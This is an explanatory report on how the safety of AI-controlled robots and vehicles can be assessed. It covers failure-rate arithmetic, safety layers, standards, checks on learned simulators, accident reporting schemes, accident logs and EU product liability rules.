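Makers of conventional safety equipment calculate its failure rate from data on its components and how they back each other up, instead of running it for 30 million hours. Suppose a stopping function has two independent channels, each with a dangerous failure rate of λ per hour, and a self-test finds any failed channel every T hours. The function fails only if both channels fail in the same interval between tests, which happens at a rate of roughly λ²T. If λ is one in 100,000 and T is 100 hours, that rate is one in 100 million per hour.

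David Brandt, technology chief of Universal Robots, writes in B&I's *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that level e requires redundancy, fault-tolerant design, certified components and a closely monitored development process. He also argues that each extra joint in a humanoid adds motors, sensors and software that can fail. His company sells simpler robot arms, but his point about complexity is sound.

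The calculation deals with random hardware faults. Standards handle design mistakes through careful specification, reviews and tests. This works reasonably well when engineers can write down what the software should do and check the code line by line, but nobody can completely specify what a person looks like to a camera.

The warehouse robot's detector often misses people crouching behind shelves. Even when its camera works and its chip computes every number correctly, the robot can still drive into someone. A second copy of the network would not help, because both copies would miss the same person. The λ²T formula only works if the channels fail independently.

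The gap can be large. Suppose a detector misses one person in 100,000 and the robot meets 20 people an hour. Even with no hardware fault, it will miss someone once every 5,000 hours on average, a rate 200 times the limit for level d. An engineer who entered only the camera's and chip's failure rates into the calculation could still report the stricter level e for the same detector. Most of the misses would injure nobody, because the person would step aside or the robot would turn before reaching them.

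### A simple safety layer around a learned controller

Engineers usually let the learned model choose movements and put a small, conventional program between it and the motors. The program compares each command with fixed limits and passes it on, reduces it or replaces it with a safe alternative. It can be short enough for engineers to test every branch or prove mathematically that the robot stays within those limits.

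Control barrier functions, which Perlo and colleagues list among the established tools for verifying robot behaviour, are one way to write such a program. In a simple version, the robot's speed towards a stationary person must satisfy

v ≤ k(d − m)

where d is the distance to the person, m is the minimum distance allowed, and k sets how gradually the robot slows down. With m at 0.5 metres and k at 2 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.5 m/s from 0.75 metres. At half a metre it must stop. If the robot can brake that quickly and the measured distance is right, the learned model can't drive it into a stationary person, however bad its decisions are.

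This also solves part of the update problem. A company can replace the vision-language-action model every month and keep using its existing evidence for the safety layer, as long as the layer, the brakes and the robot's weight stay the same.

But the layer needs to know d. A safety-rated laser scanner measures the distance to anything solid in its field of view, so it would register a person crouching in the open without recognising them as a person. It would also register a trolley the same way, which is a problem for a humanoid that has to walk up to boxes to lift them. Digit 5 instead uses AI to detect people, and a separate safety controller triggers the response. The proof for the controller then does not cover people the AI fails to detect.

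Nvidia, which supplies the safety computer, describes a similar division between a "safety brain" and a "functional brain". Its robotics director, Amit Goel, told Mint that the two must communicate often and share much more context. More context should reduce needless stops, but it also makes the safety layer more complicated and less independent of the model it checks.

Even with perfect detection, a layer that checks distance, speed and force would miss many household hazards. It would let a robot hand someone a knife blade-first, as long as the arm moved slowly. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The robot could move gently and far from anyone, but someone might cut themselves on the broken glass ten minutes later. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit would also stay within every limit. Stopping could also be dangerous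 if the robot were helping a patient to stand.

Engineers can add a rule for each hazard they think of, but a rule such as "keep the blade pointing away from people" only works if the robot correctly identifies that it is holding a knife and which end is the blade. It usually relies on a neural network for that. Tests such as ASIMOV can check this kind of judgement, but they don't produce an hourly failure rate that engineers could compare with level d. The safety layer is therefore much better suited to preventing collisions in a warehouse than to making a general helper safe in a kitchen.

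### Standards for AI inside safety functions

If the person detector has to be a learned model, someone needs to decide what evidence is enough to show that it is safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II can't fully meet those standards, but additional methods can compensate. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A narrow person detector with good test data might qualify as Class II. A large model that is the only safeguard keeping a home robot away from people would probably be Class III today.

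ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. It was still under development in 2025, and Agility wrote shortly before launching Digit 5 that it was contributing. The company wants makers to measure how well the AI performs and why it fails, and to keep monitoring it after deployment for new conditions and declining performance. Both are good ideas, but measurement still faces the 3/n problem, and monitoring that doesn't record near misses can discover a new kind of failure only after it has happened to someone.

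Standards for road vehicles are further ahead. ISO 21448 already covered hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misreading a scene in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on it with a safety process for AI in vehicles that includes requirements for training data. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can produce faster than a full standard. The maker of a humanoid robot can use its methods but can't claim to comply with it, because it covers only road vehicles.

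UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, covers autonomous products, though much of its detail concerns driverless vehicles. It requires the developer to write a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address, including machine learning, software changes and monitoring in use. This suits learned systems because the developer can combine track tests, simulation, component data and field experience in one argument. But UL 4600 sets no maximum failure rate, so two companies' products could both comply while posing very different levels of risk.

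None of these documents specifies how many examples of crouching people a robot maker should include in a training set. An ISO working group on humanoid datasets, newly formed in February 2026, may eventually address that kind of question. Franklin expects it to discuss data criteria for the safety and reliability of AI-based humanoids.

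## How could a regulator check that a learned simulator is accurate enough?

A regulator could compare the simulator's predictions with real measurements that its developer has never seen. The regulator would have to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable, and forbid using the simulator in situations where it fails this test or hasn't been tested. European vehicle authorities and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accept simulated evidence under broadly similar conditions. But they developed those conditions for simulators built from equations, and some of the checks make little sense for a neural network.

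### Simulated evidence in vehicle approval

Vehicle authorities have long accepted calculations in place of some simple physical tests. Under the general EU approval rules in *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, a manufacturer can calculate how much of the windscreen the wipers sweep, but must use a real vehicle for one test drive that checks the car's lighting.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) goes much further. It lets the makers of fully automated vehicles use simulation as a "virtual proving ground", provided they first show that the simulator is credible. The manufacturer has to:

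1. Describe the simulator, the test it is for, its assumptions and its known limits.
2. Work out how much depends on it, based on how badly an error could hurt someone and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system.
3. Document the data used to check it, and show that they cover everything the simulator is supposed to reproduce.
4. Verify the program by looking for bugs, estimating numerical errors such as rounding, and finding out which parameters affect the results most.
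5. Validate it against reality, using measures such as position, speed and the moment when braking starts, and justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for this test.
6. Estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin where necessary.
7. Store every version that produced evidence for approval, so that each result can be traced to the software behind it.

All of this goes into a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews it and may run its own physical tests. The result is an envelope, the range of conditions in which the simulator can support an approval. In the earlier example, a car learned to brake in a simulator with dry-road friction. If the manufacturer had compared simulated and real stops only on dry roads, the envelope should be limited to dry roads.

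The regulation sets no maximum error. This is reasonable because a ten-centimetre error matters more in a car park than on an empty motorway. However, the manufacturer therefore proposes its own limit, and the authority needs enough expertise to reject a lenient one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left this procedure unchanged.

### The UN rules in 2026

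The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two sets of rules because countries regulate cars under two different treaties.

UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

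The second text, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, or to give written notice that it can't. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

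The global regulation requires manufacturers to combine simulation with track and road tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) says the draft relied on safety management rather than explicit performance figures, and required simulation toolchains (sets of linked simulation programs) to be credible and their limitations to be understood. A proposal from 10 June, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

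How strict this is in practice will depend partly on a guidance document that the responsible working party was still revising in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### More proof where an error would do more harm

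The second step of the EU procedure closely resembles the method in ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices. The FDA built on that standard in guidance published in November 2023.

The engineer starts with the question that someone has to answer, such as whether an implant will crack. The next step is to define the context of use, meaning exactly what the simulation will contribute to the answer. The engineer then rates the model's risk, which depends on two things:

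- **Model influence:** how much the decision relies on the simulation compared with other evidence.
- **Decision consequence:** how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

The rating determines how demanding each check should be. In a low-risk case, it might be enough to check by eye that a simulated curve resembles the measured one. In a high-risk case, the engineer would calculate the difference between the curves and include the uncertainty in both. If the evidence isn't strong enough, the company can improve the model, collect more data or give the simulation a smaller role in the decision.

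In 2019, Tina Morrison of the FDA and colleagues published a worked example in which a simulation predicts how much a pump damages blood cells. The pump could be used to keep blood moving during a bypass operation or, for longer, to support a failing heart. The same simulation needs stronger evidence for the second use.

Engineers using this method also set their targets before they see the results, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing comparison. But the FDA's guidance covers models based on first principles, such as the laws of physics, and excludes standalone machine-learning models. The guidance would not cover a learned simulator, even if its maker used it to test a medical device.

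### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether a robot may carry medicines through its wards without an escort, at up to 1.5 m/s. The maker tested the robot in a learned simulator trained on recordings from other hospitals. In thousands of simulated trips, it always stayed at least half a metre from everyone.

The simulator needs much more proof in this case because a wrong answer could mean a broken hip. A rough check would do if the hospital only wanted to know which of two routes is faster, since a wrong answer would mean late deliveries. The simulator would have less influence on the decision if the robot also had a separate laser scanner that stopped it near obstacles.

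The most important quantity is clearance, the smallest gap between the robot and a person during an encounter. Clearance depends on how early the robot detects someone coming round a corner, how long it takes to start braking, how far it travels while braking with a full load, and how patients move. The simulated walls need to look realistic only if their appearance affects detection.

The hospital wants a real clearance of at least 0.3 metres. Since the maker counts a simulated clearance of 0.5 metres as a pass, the simulator must not overstate clearance by more than 0.2 metres. Understating clearance would make the robot look worse than it is, which could lose the maker a sale but wouldn't injure a patient.

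An outside laboratory then stages 59 encounters in each of four conditions, using dummies that follow set paths. It gives the maker the layout and the movements but holds back the measured clearances until the simulator has predicted all of them. For each condition, the table shows the run in which the simulator overstated the clearance most.

| Condition | Simulated clearance | Real clearance | Overstated by | May the hospital rely on the simulator? |
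|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adult, dry floor | 0.70 m | 0.62 m | 0.08 m | Yes |
| Wheelchair user, dry floor | 0.65 m | 0.49 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Walking adult, freshly mopped floor | 0.70 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m | No |
| Crouching child, dry floor | 0.60 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | No |

On a dry floor, the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 0.45 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. On the mopped floor, it brakes half as hard and needs 0.9 metres, but the simulator predicts 0.45 metres for both.

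In the last row, the real robot kept an acceptable distance from the child-sized dummy. The simulator still fails because its error was 0.25 metres. With an error that large, it could predict an acceptable distance from a crouching child in other cases where the real distance would be below the limit.

The simulator therefore can't be used for wet floors, crouching people or anything the laboratory didn't test, such as ramps, lifts, glass doors or a higher speed. For those cases, the hospital can run physical tests or restrict the robot, for example to 1 m/s, at which it would stop within 0.4 metres even on the mopped floor.

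By the arithmetic used earlier for failure-free trials, 59 random encounters without an excessive error give 95 percent confidence that the error is acceptable in at least 95 percent of similar encounters. Raising that to 99 percent of encounters takes 299 such runs per condition. Even then, the error could be excessive in up to 1 percent of encounters, which is a good reason to keep the laser scanner.

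The simulator is still useful after 236 real runs because the maker can now use it to vary the lighting, the load and people's walking speed thousands of times within the two approved conditions. Doing this in a real corridor would take months.

### What is harder with a neural network

The hospital's comparison would work for any simulator, because it tests only predictions. Several of the European Commission's other checks work only if someone can look inside the simulator. For example, the manufacturer may compare the program's results with exact mathematical solutions and estimate the error from dividing space and time into small steps. This shows whether a program solves its equations correctly, but a neural network can do all its arithmetic correctly and still mispredict what happens on the mopped floor.

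Sensitivity analysis has a similar problem. If friction is only implicit in the simulator's weights, an engineer can't lower its value by 10 percent and see how the braking distance changes.

Engineers can partly make up for this by testing whether the predictions are consistent with basic physics. If the robot brakes with constant force, its stopping distances from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s should be in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. Mirroring the corridor should mirror the predicted result. These checks need no real measurements, but they can only expose errors, not confirm accuracy, because a simulator that halved every braking distance would still produce the correct ratio.

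#### Plausible inventions

A conventional simulator's equations often still apply outside the conditions in which engineers checked it, although it can be wrong there. There is much less reason to trust a learned simulator where its training data are thin, yet its output may look just as convincing. If the training recordings never showed two porters pushing a bed round a corner, the simulator might generate the bed and only one porter. The simulated robot would then drive without a collision through the space where the second porter should have been.

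Under the EU regulation, validation scenarios should be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. That is a reasonable aim for a braking equation, but a regulator should be much more reluctant to accept it for a neural network. It is safer to exclude conditions by default until someone has tested the simulator in them.

The regulation also suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate uncertainty. If two learned simulators make conflicting predictions about the bed, at least one is wrong and the hospital knows where to test. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy unless the two simulators were trained on independent recordings.

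Many learned simulators also produce a different future each time they start from the same scene. The regulation already requires manufacturers to measure random variation and to be able to repeat a run exactly. The hospital should therefore ask for the spread of clearances over many runs, since a single video could show an unusually large clearance.

#### Rare events

Nobody can hold back 59 recordings of patients fainting in front of a delivery robot for testing. The laboratory can instead use a falling dummy and check parts of the event separately, including whether the simulated fall takes the right amount of time and whether the robot detects someone on the floor. The EU procedure allows separate validation for sensors, vehicles and their surroundings. Separate checks are weaker than checking the whole event, because the parts may interact in ways that nobody tested.

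A simulator can't establish how often patients faint. If fainting is rare in its output, that may only mean it was rare in the recordings it learned from. The hospital's records of falls are a better source.

#### Retraining

If the maker retrains the simulator to fix its predictions for mopped floors, its predictions for wheelchair users, which were good enough before, could also change. As long as the robot and the corridors stay the same, the real measurements remain valid, so the laboratory can repeat the comparison without staging the encounters again.

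The laboratory can't reuse the same staged encounters indefinitely, because once the maker has seen the measured clearances, it can tune the next version of the simulator to match them. The laboratory needs to stage some new encounters for each version and keep those results secret. The EU rules allow manufacturers to carry over results from earlier credibility assessments, but a regulator shouldn't allow this for a retrained network without a new comparison between simulated and measured clearances.

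#### Who is working on a method?

Zhang and colleagues recommend that NIST develop shared evaluation methods and that agencies responsible for particular sectors define the relevant operating conditions and reporting requirements.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in decisions about drugs follows the logic of V&V 40, including context of use, model influence and decision consequence. This suggests that the risk-based part of V&V 40 can be applied to learned models, even though its checks on equations can't. But the draft covers evidence on medicines and has no test for whether a simulator accurately reproduces physical properties such as the friction of a floor.

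Even a finished method would need a law requiring its use. Regulation 185 covers road vehicles such as cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so it would not apply to the hospital robot. European machinery law would normally cover the robot but doesn't regulate the simulator. For now, the hospital would have to require the comparison in its purchase contract.

### Who runs the test and who chooses the conditions?

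Zhang and colleagues also want outsiders to choose the test conditions, because independent testers are not enough. If the maker wrote the test plan and included only dry corridors, even a scrupulous laboratory would correctly report that the simulator passed every comparison, and the hospital would learn nothing about the simulator's accuracy on mopped floors.

If the hospital chose the conditions but the maker ran the tests, the maker could repeat a bad run and blame a faulty sensor for the first result. It could also adjust the simulator after seeing the measurements.

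The EU's credibility procedure guarantees neither kind of independence. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios and measures, justifies the tolerance and makes the comparison. The authority can run physical tests but doesn't have to.

The EU's new tests for automated valet parking give the approval authority more control, as it sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios. They are also the closest official equivalent to the hospital case, since they involve a slow vehicle in a confined space where people may step out. The European Commission requires testers to place an object in the vehicle's path at several points, such as behind a curve or just past a ramp. However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If a robot maker had the same freedom and specified a standing adult, the standard tests would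 not include a crouching child.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars but cannot approve or ban them, uses a practical compromise. Under its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a manufacturer first compares its simulation with physical tests, then uses it to predict the car's results across a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP physically tests the car in a random selection of those conditions.

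Checking cells at random makes it risky for a maker to submit a simulator that is accurate only in convenient conditions. If the predictions were wrong in 10 percent of cells, 20 random checks would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one wrong cell (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the checks can only find errors inside the grid, so for the hospital robot, someone other than the maker would have to ensure that the grid included wet floors and people below standing height.

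### When only the vendor has a suitable simulator

A public body that buys a self-driving shuttle or an inspection drone needs to know how the machine will behave in situations too rare or dangerous to stage repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues point out that simulation is often the only practical way to test this at scale, and that the vendor's own simulator is often the most useful. An accurate simulator depends on details of the machine's sensors, software, operating data and known weaknesses, which the vendor may treat as trade secrets.

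Without access to the simulator or an independently validated alternative, a buyer has to trust the vendor both to build the machine and to prove that it works. The buyer may be unable to tell a robust machine from one that works well only in conditions the vendor picked. A hospital that has rebuilt its delivery service around one company's robots also has less power to demand better evidence.

A contract could reduce this dependence without forcing the vendor to hand over its model. It could give the hospital the right to submit its own scenarios, such as 200 encounters based on its floor plans and accident records. The vendor would run them on a fixed version of the simulator and return the predicted clearances and the settings needed to repeat each run. The laboratory would then measure 20 of these encounters, chosen at random. The same right should apply after every significant update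 to the robot or the simulator.

Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep detailed results secret, since they could help a competitor copy the robot or an attacker find its blind spots. Confidential testing by an outside laboratory would address most of this concern. A contract that lets the buyer see only a summary score is harder to justify, because that score could come entirely from tests in dry corridors.

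An independent simulator would give the buyer more freedom, and Zhang and colleagues want public funding for shared simulation environments. But a general hospital simulator might represent a particular robot's cameras and brakes poorly, so the simulator would also need to be compared with reality.

Few hospitals have the staff to design 200 scenarios or question a vendor's error estimates. A national purchasing body could do most of this work once on behalf of all the hospitals that buy the same robot, leaving each hospital to check its own floors, corners and lighting.

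## After an accident, what is recorded, who is told and who is liable?

The United States has a dedicated scheme for reporting automated-vehicle crashes, while injuries from factory and home robots go through general channels for workplace accidents or faulty products. These reports do not normally show what the machine perceived or predicted, so an injured person may struggle to find out which company was at fault. New EU liability rules should make this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But the best evidence about a robot's decision is often a recording of someone's home or workplace, and data-protection law limits how much of it a company may keep.

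### Crashes of automated vehicles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operational design domain, and Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report only if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. For an automated driving system, companies must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, an inflated airbag or a tow-away, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Many minor crashes go into monthly reports. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by insurers, calls the order the only national crash-reporting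 requirement for such vehicles.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. Rear-end collisions made up 31 percent of the crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, and in 97 percent of these the other driver ran into the automated car. The car was stationary in about 60 percent of the crashes that happened while the system was driving. The total number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of how often the software makes a dangerous mistake. The 144 crashes in which a vehicle drove forwards into something are more relevant. Of these, 21 involved a pedestrian or an animal, though a safety driver had control in a few cases.

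The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports more than 590 Waymo crashes in California in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Waymo's fleet also grew, and its crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may come from a June 2025 rule change that lets companies leave out some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. Before then, they had to report every crash involving an automated driving system.

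Waymo's cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes, and the Los Angeles Times found no sign that Waymo was at fault in any of them. A human driver caused a pile-up in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates that crash to January 2025. A motorcyclist died in Arizona in 2025 and a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026.

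The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so its data alone can't show whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's own calculation that, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its vehicles had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. IIHS independently found 81 percent fewer over about 50 million miles. Their close agreement is good evidence that the vehicles are safer, but the cities have almost no snow, and Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points to a weaker result in Austin.

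Records of Level 2 assistance are much less reliable. In 2024, two Ford cars using the company's BlueCruise system drove into stationary vehicles and killed three people. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that federal accident investigators blamed drivers' overreliance on the system, among other factors. The investigators noted that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often can't report properly. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that only hears about them from customers. Ranking companies by number of reports would therefore penalise the one with better records.

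The public sees even less than NHTSA does. Companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. An outsider would most need these three fields to judge the software. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions limit what anyone can learn about fatal crashes that Tesla reported.

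Even a public crash report can leave out the information that matters most here, which is what the vehicle's software predicted. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from October 2026. A Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a pickup truck that was driving the wrong way down a one-way street. As the truck turned, its trailer hit the stationary car. The report describes each vehicle's movements and the passenger's trip to hospital, but not how the software predicted the trailer would move.

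The order doesn't require a crash report when a robotaxi causes harm without a collision, for example if it blocks an ambulance and the patient dies. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

### Injuries from factory robots and humanoids

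Robots injured workers long before anyone controlled them with learned models. US records show 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. According to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of them, and in many cases a robot struck someone who was maintaining it.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in the serious-injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, most commonly resulting in finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. The reports cover only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions. They also omit 22 states and territories that run their own workplace-safety programmes, according to *Severe Work-Related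 Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. One of these is California, where many robotics companies are based.

Insurance claims also cover less serious injuries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved no more than a week off work. Claims fell by 51 percent over the period. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, which no robot's controller could have prevented. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, more than 95 percent of them in manufacturing.

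None of these figures should be used as an injury rate for robots with learned models. The data end between 2017 and 2022, before such robots were common. The Ohio researchers had to find cases by searching for words such as "robot" and "cobot" and then reading 2,399 short descriptions. They noted whether each robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and switched on, but not what kind of software controlled it. Anyone repeating the study for the 2020s will have trouble distinguishing a vision-language-action model from a conventional program unless employers start recording the type of control software.

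For humanoids, the evidence consists of individual cases, such as the robot that kicked a child during a performance in China. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI sued it, alleging that he lost his job after warning that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims. Such cases show that humanoids can be dangerous, but nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many hours they have worked near people.

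### One broken wrist, three reporting duties

Suppose a machine in the United States knocks someone over and breaks their wrist. An ambulance takes them to hospital, where a doctor puts the wrist in plaster and sends them home the same day.

| Machine | Who must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | The company that makes or operates it | NHTSA | Within five days of learning of the crash |
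| Factory robot | The employer | OSHA | No urgent report, because the hospital did not admit the worker |
| Home robot | The maker, importer or seller, if the accident suggests a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | CPSC | Within 24 hours of having information that supports that conclusion |

The employer would have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours if the hospital had admitted the factory worker, and within eight hours if the worker had died. Even without a hospital admission, an employer that keeps injury records must normally record the broken wrist. But these duties fall on the employer, who may know nothing about the robot's software, and the robot's developer might never hear about the accident. If ten factories each recorded one such injury, perhaps nobody would notice that all ten robots ran the same model.

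A home robot's owner has no duty to report an accident to anyone. Before the company reports one, it has to learn of the accident and decide whether it points to a hazard, and it may misjudge that by honest mistake or because doing so suits its interests. A robotaxi company doesn't have to make that judgement. NHTSA notes that its older reporting rules did not work for automated vehicles partly because they applied only after someone had alleged a defect. The rules for home robots have some of the same weakness.

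In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of accidents in which a consumer product kills or seriously harms someone. The AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, normally within 15 days. For robots that count as machinery, this duty depends on rules the Commission must write by August 2028.

Reporting accidents creates work for companies. NHTSA used to require them to report the worst crashes within one day, but extended this to five after finding that its own follow-up often took several days. It estimates that its 2025 changes together reduced the annual work from 31,319 hours to 19,208. A scheme for robots could copy the current version, with a short deadline for serious injuries and a monthly summary of the rest. It should also collect the number of hours robots operate near people, since the vehicle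 scheme's most obvious flaw is its lack of mileage data.

### What a useful log would contain

Zhang and colleagues propose that embodied systems keep a time-stamped log of what they perceive, the state they infer from it and the action they take as a result. Investigators could then reconstruct an accident and decide whether the developer, deployer, operator or integrator had failed in its duty of care. The integrator is the company that combines a robot, its software and its tools into a working installation.

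In this example, a patient steps out of a side room onto a freshly mopped floor, 0.8 metres in front of the hospital delivery robot from the previous section. The robot hits the patient and breaks their hip. Its maker had set a limit of 1 m/s for wet floors. At that speed, the robot travels 0.1 metres while it reacts and 0.4 metres while it brakes, so it should have stopped 0.3 metres short of the patient. The table shows three logs that could explain the collision.

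| | Sensor fault | Model error | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | An empty corridor, in a camera image two seconds old | The patient, in a current image | The patient, in a current image |
| State inferred | Path clear | Path clear | Patient 0.8 m ahead |
| Action | Continued at 1 m/s | Continued at 1 m/s | Braked immediately, from 1.5 m/s |

In the first two cases, the robot inferred the same state and did the same thing, so an investigator can tell them apart only by the image and its time stamp. In the third, the camera and the model both worked, but the robot was moving at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor and needed 1.05 metres to react and stop, so it hit the patient at about 0.8 m/s.

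The three-part log shows that the robot was going too fast but not why. If a porter had switched off the wet-floor limit to save time, the hospital would be at least partly responsible. If a software update had reset the limit, there would have been no misuse. So the log also needs to record the software version and every change to the settings, including who made it.

Even a complete log shows only what went wrong technically. The sensor fault might also be a design fault, because a carefully designed robot would have detected that its image was two seconds old and stopped. Zhang and colleagues list other questions a court would have to answer, such as whether the deployer used the system outside the setting where it was tested, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the hardware supplier chose sensors the model couldn't handle.

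The middle row is hardest to fill in for a vision-language-action model, which may never produce a readable statement such as "path clear". Investigators could run the stored images through the same version of the model, then edit the patient out and run them again. If the planned movement stayed the same, the patient's presence had probably not affected it. This test works only if the developer kept that exact version and the robot saved the images.

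### Do the EU's retention periods conflict?

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires such data to be kept for one year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these rules contradictory, but a company can comply with both by keeping the data for one year.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and to keep the data available for one year after collection. Article 19 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 26 gives the company using the system a similar duty. A company that keeps the relevant data for a year satisfies both minimums.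 The AI Act's period no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission could choose one period when it writes the new machinery rules.

Perlo and colleagues have a stronger case when they call the requirements hazy. "Data on the safety-related decision-making process" could mean the camera image or just a log entry that the robot did not brake. The one-year rule also depends on the undefined phrase "self-evolving", so it may not cover a frozen detector. A separate rule requires a five-year record of interventions and of the versions of safety software installed after sale. That record would help in the case of the reset speed limit.

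The bigger problem is that the one-year record exists only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law. Injured people normally have three years to claim under the EU's new liability directive, so a patient who spends 14 months recovering before seeing a lawyer could find that the company had lawfully deleted the only data that explained the accident. A simple remedy would be to require the company to keep the log of any accident it knows about until the deadline for claims has passed.

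### Software, updates and proof under the new liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer is liable for an injury caused by a defective product even if nobody was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

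The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The developer of a model inside a robot can therefore be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for the robot.

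Manufacturers now remain liable for defects caused by their updates or by missing security updates, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. They used to have a defence if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale, which would be far too generous for a robot whose maker replaces its model every month. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

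The injured patient still has to prove three things: the injury, the defect and the connection between them. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log, while protecting its trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
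- If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the injury, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. For the model error, the log would show a clear image of the patient next to the inference "path clear", so the patient might not need the last rule. Without the log, that rule could decide the case.

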